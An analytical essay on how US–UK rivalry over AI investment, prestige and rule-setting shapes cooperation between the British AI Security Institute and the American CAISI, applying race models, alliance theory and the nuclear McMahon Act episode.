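# Competition and AI safety cooperation between the United States and its close allies

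## What the allies compete for and what they share

The United States and its close allies test advanced AI models together while competing for the investment, talent and influence that AI brings. In September 2026, the White House asked two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, to keep new models from British government testers until American agencies had examined them. It dropped the request in October.

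The official reason, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was to make American systems secure before partners saw the models. The official who gave it also offered a different kind of reason, that the developers are American companies. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. The episode raises the questions of whether cooperation on AI safety can survive rivalry between allies, and how far national prestige (standing in the eyes of other states and of voters) and industrial interests (sales, investment, jobs and subsidies) decide what governments treat as a safety question. Britain is the main case because its AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more testing with American developers than any other allied body.

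### Four kinds of AI leadership

In November 2026 the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI" (super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI), as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gave a chapter to Britain's international leadership. The White House and the committee are unlikely to mean the same thing by "leadership". A country can lead by building frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), by owning the chips and data centres that train and run them, by earning more from AI than other countries do, whoever built the models, or by setting the tests, standards and laws that other countries adopt.

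Britain has no realistic claim to lead in building frontier models if only British-owned models count. A 2025 essay in The Geopolitics ranks the country's AI industry third, behind those of the United States and China, but notes its poor record of keeping leading AI companies under domestic ownership. France has a domestically owned developer, Mistral, but its models trail the American ones. No other ally has a company at the frontier.

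Google DeepMind is hard to class as British or American. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own research group in California. The merged company builds frontier models and has its headquarters in London. Britain therefore gets the researchers, their salaries and the firms they later start, while an American parent decides what to build and who may see it before release. Both governments have some power over the company, since a British law could cover its work in London and an American order could bind its owner. It has a research memorandum with Britain's AI Security Institute, and in May 2026 it signed a testing agreement with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as did Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge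 Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. How well Britain is doing in models depends on whether one counts the company as British or American, so anyone claiming British leadership needs to state which they chose.

Britain competes more to host computing power than to own it. The Geopolitics argues that the country badly needs foreign capital to build data centres and that the United States is the obvious source. The technology department's annual report, DSIT (2026), counts five AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract AI investment and jobs. A data centre in Wales brings some investment and jobs whoever owns it, but it does not by itself give Britain sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity the country can keep using without another government's permission.

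Earning money from AI is more open, since a bank or a hospital can profit from a model someone else trained. The British government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back domestic firms. Some of the hoped-for income would come from safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the British trade in checking and certifying AI systems at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year.

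Allies have their best chance in setting the rules. The EU can use law and the size of its market, while Britain relies on expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Several national institutes run their tests on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by the blogger tomsmilton, describes early bets such as AISI as a source of growth and international leverage. In April 2026, after AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Kendall wanted to use such work, with France, Germany and Canada, to help shape a technology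 that the United States and China dominate.

Britain can most plausibly compete for leadership in AI testing, where it also cooperates with Washington. A government that wants the world to adopt its test methods has a selfish reason to share them freely, and in that case the pursuit of prestige encourages cooperation. But Britain's standing as a tester depends on American models, and the American government also wants to set the rules.

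### The two institutes

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The Biden administration announced an American institute at about the same time and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards.

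Britain's AISI is larger than the American CAISI, although Britain has the smaller AI industry. DSIT reports that AISI has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. ABC News puts that at about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. A bill that the House science committee advanced in June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

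CAISI has been unstable as well as small. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This matters to allies because sharing knowledge with CAISI requires counterparts who stay in their jobs and are allowed to speak.

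Neither institute can compel a developer to share a model. AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Outsiders know little about the terms of the wider American testing scheme because the White House has declined to hand over key documents on it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The US government can press American developers in other ways, including through export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, while Britain has much less leverage.

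Both bodies had "AI Safety Institute" in their names until 2025, when each dropped the word "safety". Britain made the change first, on 14 February, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed its body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* attributed the new name to a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

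In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave a more combative reason. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had too long been an excuse for censorship and regulation. He said the centre would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and work for American dominance of international AI standards. The administration renamed the centre CAISSI in the autumn of 2026, and the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

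Kyle said that AISI's work would stay the same under its new name, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start, so the British change was at least partly one of presentation. Britain may also have changed its idea of risk to please Washington or win investment, though the evidence does not prove this. The Geopolitics argues that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had signalled an intent to follow Trump in playing down AI safety. It cites Britain's decision in February 2025, the month of the renaming, to join the United States in declining to sign an international agreement on AI. The British announcement also combined safety policy with industrial policy by including an agreement with Anthropic meant to help the economy grow. It is clearer that the American and British institutes had more to do together after both were renamed, because both put weapons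 and cyber-attacks at the centre of their work. Britain had also openly removed bias from its institute's agenda.

### How a pre-deployment test works

Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. Details vary, but a test usually runs like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on what the testers may see, for how long, and what they may publish.
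2. The developer opens a near-final version of the model to the testers, normally through a connection to its own servers. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer. Testers often want a version with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a dangerous request does not reveal whether it could have carried it out.
3. The testers set the model tasks in the areas that worry them, such as breaking into a mock computer network or solving problems in a biology laboratory. Software such as Inspect runs many of these tasks automatically, and specialists probe further by hand.
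4. The testers compare the results with those of earlier models and, where they can, of human experts.
5. They report to the developer, which may strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead unchanged.

The developer's consent matters at nearly every point. Before release, nobody outside the company can access the model without its help, and only the company can switch off the safeguards or allow enough time for thorough testing. Waiting for release only partly solves the problem, because any warning then comes late and some models never go on general sale. Anthropic, for example, at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations.

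Anyone can download open-weight models, so testing them does not require the developer's consent. CAISI has assessed several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and NIST lists the results beside CAISI's joint work with AISI. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If the British institute could study only open models, it would therefore see a new level of hacking skill about half a year after closed models reached it. That delay is a fair first measure of what access to American closed models is worth to Britain.

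### Three levels of cooperation

Governments can cooperate on AI safety at three levels, each requiring them to risk or give up more than the one before. The first is knowledge sharing, the exchange of test methods, results, staff and warnings. A government loses little by sharing a method, because it can still use it. The second is model access, which is permission to use or test a particular model. The developer or its government can withdraw that permission, but access puts commercial secrets, and perhaps dangerous capabilities, within a foreign government's reach. The third is mutual restraint, an agreement in which each side gives up some speed or advantage for safety, for instance by delaying a release until both countries' testers have finished. Each side must also trust the other to keep its part of the agreement.

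A signed agreement is weak evidence of cooperation at any of these levels. The memorandum of understanding that the two institutes signed in 2024 stated an intention but was not binding. How they behave under strain is better evidence. Knowledge sharing survives competition if the institutes keep publishing together and exchanging staff through a trade quarrel or a change of government, and above all if each passes on findings that embarrass its own country's companies. It is failing if they come to share only general methods and findings about Chinese models, or if warnings reach the ally only once the press has them.

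The best evidence of cooperation on model access would be British testers receiving the most sensitive American models before release, with enough time and with safeguards turned off, when Washington had some reason to refuse. A binding right of access would be stronger evidence still. Withdrawal of access would be evidence against cooperation, as would less visible losses such as a weaker version of the model, a cut in testing time from two weeks to two days, or the use of access as a bargaining chip in trade talks. Access that is withdrawn and then restored is mixed evidence, because it suggests that somebody in Washington valued the arrangement but also shows that Washington controls it.

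Mutual restraint requires the strongest evidence. Both sides must have accepted a loss and kept accepting it while one of them could have gained by breaking the agreement. A company that delays its own model does not meet that test, nor does a government that makes only its ally wait. The absence of such an agreement is harder to interpret, because competition may have prevented it or the governments may not have thought the danger great enough to justify the loss.

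It is often hard to tell whether a government is withholding a model from its allies because it fears a leak or because it wants to give its own firms a head start. Its later decisions may indicate the motive. A government concerned about security has reason to restrict models with dangerous capabilities, both at home and abroad, and to lift the restrictions once defenders have fixed the weaknesses those models could exploit. Commercial advantage is the more likely explanation if the United States also withholds harmless models from allies, or if American firms can buy a model that allied governments are not allowed to test.

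## What theory predicts for friendly rivals

Economists and political scientists have theories about rivals that share a danger and about allies of unequal strength. They didn't design these theories for governments that test AI models together, so each needs some adapting before it predicts anything about knowledge sharing, model access or mutual restraint.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

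A team values its own safe success at 1, another team's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The letter e stands for "enmity", which measures how much a team minds another's safe victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Industrial interests and national prestige can raise e even between friends, because a government may wish its ally well and still want the jobs and the credit for itself.

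Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

1. It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the follower expects (1 − e)s.
2. It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, it must set its own safety just below s − D. That is also roughly what it expects to gain, since it values its own success at 1.

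Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later derived it as a special case of a more general model, in which the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's.

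If the leader is ahead by 0.1, its safety against a complete enemy (e = 1) is 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Against a friendlier rival with e = 0.2, its safety is 0.5. At e = 0.1 or less, it can be completely safe. Against a complete enemy, it would need a lead ten times as large to be that safe.

Friendliness also lowers the average risk of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues calculate for teams whose capabilities are random, so its benefit does not depend on assuming a particular lead. If capabilities vary over as wide a range as safety does, their formula for two teams gives an average risk of 67% at e = 1 and 42% at e = 0.5.

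Britain does not fit the role of follower well, since no British-owned company builds frontier models. It is closer to a bystander that would share in a disaster. It cannot put pressure on the leader by cutting corners, but it also has little restraint to offer in return for the leader's. *Racing to the precipice* also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. That assumption suits a worldwide catastrophe better than a cyber-attack, since an attacker using an American model might hit British hospitals and leave American ones alone.

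### Adding a hostile third team

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmities only as a possible refinement. This example extends their model with a third team that is 0.1 behind the leader and has e = 1. The third team gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will overtake if it can do so with any safety above zero, which is possible whenever the leader's safety is above 0.1. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at 0.1, whether its ally's enmity is 0.2, 0.1 or zero. With several rivals, the leader's safety is the lowest of their values of D/e, and a friendly ally's value is rarely the lowest.

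On these numbers, the United States and Britain could trust each other completely and still face a 90% chance of disaster if China were hostile and close behind. An agreement between the two allies to slow down would not help, because the hostile team would win.

The allies could respond by pooling their efforts to widen the lead. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), part of an Atlantic Council plan for sustaining American leadership in AI, makes a similar argument for cross-border coalitions and shared public institutions. In the extended model, if pooling doubled the lead over the hostile team to 0.2, the leader's safety would also double, but the chance of disaster would still be 80%. Merging also removes a competitor. With equal enmity of 1 and the same random capabilities as before, the original formula gives a 75% risk for three teams and 67% for two.

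But pooling widens the lead only if the allies add capability. Britain could contribute researchers, money and skill in testing, but it has no frontier programme of its own to merge with the American ones. The leader must also use its extra lead for safety. In the model it has no other use for the lead, whereas a real company or government might use it to win customers or build a still more powerful system. The lead might not grow at all if China responded to an allied programme by speeding up its own, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

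Allies could also raise the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2 by halving the hostile team's enmity. In a further extension of the model, halving the speed that the leader gives up for each unit of safety would have the same effect. Better test methods might do this by letting a developer find dangerous behaviour in days instead of weeks. Knowledge sharing between AISI and CAISI could therefore be useful even if China remained as hostile as before.

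Access to AI models is harder to judge because it might reduce the lead. If a leak from British testers halved the leader's advantage over the hostile team, the leader's safety would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. An American official who wants to restrict access for security reasons and a British official who wants more joint testing can both appeal to the same theoretical model. They would disagree about how likely a leak is and how much the testers would find.

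### Luck, secrecy and catching up

In *Racing to the precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each being capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each side has an equal chance of winning, and when m is very large, even a tiny advantage decides the winner. States generally take more risks when m is high, because cutting corners then improves their chances more. A government that believes more computing power will reliably produce better models is likely to see the race as decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype for this reason, citing experts who thought that transformative AI was decades away. The warning about exaggerated certainty still makes sense, but AI progress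 since 2023 has made that forecast much less reassuring.

These models also bear on how openly allies should share test results. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams, e = 0.5 and capabilities varying as widely as safety, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Between complete enemies (e = 1), openness can instead raise the risk, from 33% to 42% if capabilities vary twice as widely. A team that knows it is far behind has little reason to take risks, whereas two teams that know they are close will both skimp on safety.

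Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is often safer than secrecy, even between bitter rivals, as long as luck matters enough. In their example with e = 0.9, openness is riskier only when m is above 6. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States built missiles quickly because its Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

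Friendly governments should therefore gain from telling each other what their models can do. Publishing the same results is riskier if a hostile state learns from them that it has almost caught up. This gives the two institutes a reason to publish less than they share with each other, which would make their cooperation hard for outsiders to assess.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add time to the race model. States learn more about a technology over time, and at each stage they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. The authors think it unlikely that Britain would sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapon, while an adversary such as Russia might. The most dangerous follower is hostile and just capable enough to win by being reckless. If it catches up, the risk can fall, because it no longer needs to be reckless to win.

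The two models disagree about whether a wider lead makes a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race is always more dangerous when each team knows the others' capabilities. In Stafford and colleagues' model, widening the lead over a capable and hostile rival can make that rival more reckless, unless the lead becomes so large that the rival gives up. This weakens the case for pooling further, since a modest increase in the lead could be worse than none. Stafford and colleagues also find that two leaders and one follower can sometimes be safer than a single leader or a three-way tie, but their three racers are all equally hostile to one another. They caution governments against trying to manage the gap between great powers when reducing enmity might work better.

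The model also suggests that small safety improvements can backfire. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy their most advanced technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they hold back. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead them to deploy, making a disaster more likely overall. The effect is more common when enmity is low, because friendly rivals are more willing to hold back when deployment is dangerous. For AISI and CAISI, this means that a partial safeguard can do harm if developers treat it as permission to release. Against a hostile rival that would deploy anyway, the same safeguard reduces the risk.

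*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines something closer to mutual restraint, in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact can be self-enforcing if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the pact works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. China would be a more natural partner for this bargain than Britain, since the United States has little reason to reward Britain for forgoing a technology it is not building.

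*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about restraint of any kind. It models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and all players suffer the same catastrophe if something goes wrong. In its model, the fear of coming second makes waiting so much less valuable that players race however large the catastrophe would be. If that is right, better evidence of danger will not be enough to produce restraint, and governments would also have to reduce the reward for coming first.

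These results follow from the models' assumptions. Nobody has measured e, D or m for real governments, so the models can help analysts compare situations but not estimate the probability of an AI disaster.

### Depending on a stronger ally

The race models leave out one ally's heavy dependence on the other, which dominates relations between London and Washington. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that allies fear both abandonment, where a partner fails to support them, and entrapment, where it drags them into its own quarrels. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. For example, a state that shows loyalty to avoid abandonment may encourage its partner to behave more aggressively.

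For Britain, abandonment could mean losing access to American models, or hearing about a dangerous capability only after criminals had used it. Entrapment could mean having to join an American contest with China on Washington's terms. For Washington, entrapment may mean allied rules that bind American companies, since it has little reason to expect that Britain will drag it into a conflict over AI. Lutnick complained about burdensome foreign regulation when he renamed the American institute, which fits this fear.

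In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain that weaker allies feel both fears more strongly because they have little control over their partner and few alternatives, whereas a strong state can usually refuse to join an ally's conflict and can manage without any particular ally. The paper examines how South Korea handled three crises between the United States and North Korea from 1993 to 2018. South Korea tried to restrain Washington through private consultation, sought support from other countries and offered inducements to the North, while showing its loyalty to the alliance.

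If Britain behaves in the same way over AI, it will share its knowledge generously and keep its complaints mostly private. It will also look for other partners, but present them as an addition to the American relationship. Kendall's proposal to work with France, Germany and Canada could be an early example. Snyder's theory also suggests that the United States will prefer informal memorandums and revocable access over a treaty that guarantees access, because a weak, ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally.

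Snyder found that alliances are less fragile when two powers dominate the world, because their allies have no better partner to turn to. He thought this helped to explain why NATO's members could keep quarrelling. Chatham House (2026) judges that the United States and China are still firmly ahead in frontier AI. Snyder's argument therefore predicts repeated disputes over access without a final break.

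It is unclear how far the theory applies. Some scholars question how often entrapment happens at all, although Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that policymakers should take it seriously. Snyder was also writing about war, in which abandoning an ally could mean its conquest. Losing two weeks of testing is much less serious, so Britain may be more willing to argue about it. Finally, Snyder deliberately left out domestic politics, which is a large omission for AI because private companies own the models.

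### Control of a chokepoint

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can use economic connections against others. Networks of money, goods and information often have a few central hubs that everyone else must use. A state can watch what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both monitor and cut off users of the system that banks use to send each other payment messages. On the internet, the United States could monitor traffic but had no domestic institutions that could force companies to exclude other countries.

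Washington meets both conditions for frontier models. Its laws cover the leading developers, and it can use export controls to decide who may have their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models as American control of a chokepoint. The theory predicts that Washington will withhold access, or threaten to, when it wants something from an ally, perhaps in an unrelated dispute. Joint testing could also have a modest panopticon effect, because British testers working on a developer's servers may reveal which dangers worry them and how they look for them.

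Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, warns that if a state overuses a chokepoint, it can drive others to find alternatives. China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, which weakened China's power to coerce in the long term. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to AI. American leverage will last only if American models stay well ahead and allies find the terms of dependence credible enough to stay.

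Drezner also complains that analysts use "weaponized" too freely, and the complaint is partly fair here. A bank joins a payment network because other banks are on it, so leaving by itself is almost pointless. A British tester or hospital, however, can switch models without waiting for others to do the same. Model access may therefore be closer to ordinary dependence on a supplier, which is easier to escape, than to dependence on a network. But Drezner notes that technologies with very large fixed costs are harder to displace, and few technologies cost as much to develop as a frontier model.

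Allies' alternatives limit American power. Since open models soon catch up on cyber tasks, Washington can deny an ally only about half a year of progress. That delay is serious when attackers have the newer models but tolerable for most other purposes. Chatham House reports that a growing number of countries want trusted alternatives because they fear relying too heavily on others. Yet Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. Dependence on American technology can lead an ally to seek alternatives and still give it reason to cooperate in the meantime.

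### Who pays for safety

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser asked why some NATO members spent so much more on defence than others. They treated security as a collective good. Once one ally has deterred an enemy, the others benefit whether they helped or not, so they have reason to spend too little. The largest member gains most from its own spending and ends up paying a disproportionate share. In 1964, NATO's larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

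Testing frontier models looks like a similar good. If AISI finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, users everywhere benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect in technology races, where states invest less in safety when part of the benefit goes to their rivals. Free riding should therefore produce too little testing overall, with the United States paying for most of it.

Yet Britain spends about eight times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI. Since the American economy is nearly eight times as large, Britain spends about sixty times as much relative to its income. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it leaves out tests by other American agencies and by developers. Even so, simple free riding does not explain why the smaller ally has built the larger institute.

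Later economists, including Todd Sandler, pointed out that military spending often produces private benefits as well as shared ones. An army that helps to defend an alliance can also respond to floods at home. AISI may bring Britain early warnings, influence in Washington and customers for its AI assurance firms. If those benefits explain why Britain funds AISI, British commitment to testing should be fairly robust, but dull work that benefits everyone equally would be more at risk than work that brings Britain access or attention.

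### Domestic interests

Governments also negotiate with their own companies, legislators and voters. Robert Putnam, in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), described international bargaining as a two-level game in which leaders negotiate with each other and must then get enough support at home. He called the set of agreements that could win that support a "win-set". Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. A leader with a small win-set may get better terms, because they can credibly claim that domestic opponents would reject further concessions.

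Knowledge sharing should be easy on this account, since companies give up little by exchanging test methods. Model access has more potential opponents, because a developer may worry about its secrets and an American security agency may want to see the model first. Mutual restraint has the clearest losers, because a company that delays a release gives up sales and investors may punish it. Even if a president and a prime minister both wanted such an agreement, American companies could appeal to Congress by arguing that the country would fall behind China. Putnam also distinguished deliberate cheating from promises that a leader makes in good faith but cannot keep. A British prime minister who promised Washington access to a model, for example, could not deliver it if the developer refused.

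Putnam's theory also suggests that governments are most likely to keep a risk on the safety agenda if they can address it without imposing large costs on their own firms. Testing whether AI could help terrorists make biological weapons has few opponents, because few companies profit from that use. Rules on bias, labour or copyright, however, would affect products that companies already sell. Both institutes narrowed their work in 2025, which fits this pattern. It also fits the simpler explanation that weapons and cyber-attacks could do more harm, and the two explanations are hard to separate. A better test would be a severe risk that is expensive for home companies to control, such as one that only a long delay in release could reduce.

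The theory's main weakness is that analysts often work out the win-set after the event. If an agreement fails, they conclude that domestic support was missing, and almost any result then seems to confirm the theory. To use it properly, analysts need to identify the powerful groups and their interests before negotiations begin. The theory also fits legislation and treaties better than decisions a president can take alone. The White House could ask developers to delay British testing, and later drop the request, without any vote.

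### Prestige as a scarce good

Governments sometimes want status for its own sake. Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) compares some expensive state projects to luxury goods, which attract buyers partly because they are costly and visible. An aircraft carrier can raise a country's status even if a cheaper weapon would defend it better. Jonathan Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) treats status as a place in a ranking, which means one country can rise only if another falls. States that receive less recognition than they think they deserve, compared with countries they consider peers, are more likely to start conflicts.

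Applied to AI, this work predicts that allies will cooperate best when they seek recognition for different things. The United States can have the most powerful models while Britain has the most respected testers, and each can praise the other without lowering its own standing. Trouble is more likely when both want to write the international rules, or when two institutes want credit for the same discovery. Prestige should also affect which tests governments pay for. A first report on a famous new model attracts much more attention than a check six months later on whether the developer has fixed the problems it found, although the later check may do more for safety.

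Seeking prestige can help safety, as when it leads a country to build a good institute or, in Britain's case, to host a summit. It can also make friendly rivals less careful. In the race model, a government that would find an ally's success humiliating has a higher e than one that cares only about the economic results. That increase could matter a good deal between two countries that both build frontier models, but between the United States and Britain it is more likely to produce arguments over credit and leadership than a dangerous race.

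Prestige and influence are hard to tell apart as motives because they lead to much the same behaviour. A country may host a summit to look important, or because hosts get to set the agenda. Status is also not always scarce, since belonging to the group of countries with bodies like AISI can raise the standing of every member, including Britain as its founder. Stronger evidence for the prestige explanation would be a government giving up influence for visibility, for instance by publishing test results early when waiting would have persuaded the developer to make a larger change.

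### Predictions

The theories differ on who should pay for testing and how much allies can rely on access, so evidence on those points can help choose between them. All give reasons to expect knowledge sharing to be easier than mutual restraint.

| Theory | Knowledge sharing | Model access | Mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race model with a hostile third team | Continues, especially where it makes safety cheaper | Depends on the risk of a leak to the rival | Fails unless the hostile rival takes part |
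| Snyder on alliances | Britain shares generously to avoid abandonment | Washington keeps access easy to withdraw, and disputes recur without a final break | Britain mostly follows Washington's pace |
| Farrell and Newman on chokepoints | Continues, since methods are hard to cut off | Washington uses access as leverage until allies find substitutes | Washington sees little need to bargain |
| Olson and Zeckhauser on free riding | Allies test too little, and the United States pays most | Allies use American results and do few tests themselves | Each country waits for others to bear the cost |
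| Putnam on domestic politics | Easy, because few groups lose | Depends on developers and security agencies | Companies that would lose sales resist it |
| Gilady and Renshon on status | Works best when allies seek credit for different things | Britain seeks early access to the most famous models | Governments compete to lead any agreement |

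## Earlier technologies: nuclear weapons and airliners

Theories of alliances do not settle how far a weaker country can rely on a stronger one for access to a dangerous technology. Britain faced this problem after it helped the United States develop the atomic bomb. It lost access to American nuclear secrets in 1946 and regained it in 1958. Cooperation has been steadier in civil aviation, where countries whose manufacturers compete for the same orders have long accepted each other's safety certificates.

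### The wartime partnership and the McMahon Act

Britain had an early lead in developing the atomic bomb. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. In July 1941 a committee of scientists set out how to build one. By September, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Winston Churchill's government had become the first to decide to go ahead. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed little interest because they thought they were ahead. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned against putting Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour.

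Within a year, the two countries' positions had reversed. The American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium. The minister in charge, John Anderson, called British research "a dwindling asset", and the Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists into the project. Britain had missed a period of about a year in which it could have bargained as an equal.

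In the UK and US governments' *Quebec Agreement* (1943), signed on 19 August, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that their countries would never use the atomic bomb against each other, and would use it against others or share information about it with them only if both agreed. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange ideas freely, but information about building and running large plants would depend on separate arrangements. Britain also gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, so industrial interests were part of the bargain even in wartime. British scientists then joined the project. *Crucial?* (Lee, 2022) examines the long argument over how much they contributed, with assessments ranging from "crucial" to "practically nil".

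Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt told nobody in his government, and the promise had no effect. In November 1945 President Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. According to a later State Department briefing paper (Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*), they soon disagreed about what this meant. Attlee asked for help with the plants Britain planned to build. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science and would not have signed the memorandum otherwise.

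Senator Brien McMahon's bill on atomic energy originally allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project later went to prison. Legislators changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Truman signed the McMahon Act that August. It barred Americans from giving restricted nuclear data, civilian or military, to any foreign country, with a maximum penalty of death.

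Washington feared spies, worried about building plutonium reactors in Britain, which was so exposed to attack, and did not want to disturb talks at the United Nations on international control. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) adds that the Truman administration hoped to use its monopoly as leverage over the Soviet Union and saw no advantage in helping Britain, the country most likely to build the next bomb. The fear of spies was reasonable, but the law came too late to deal with the worst of them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, passed Moscow secrets he had obtained while working at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, three years after Congress shut Britain out.

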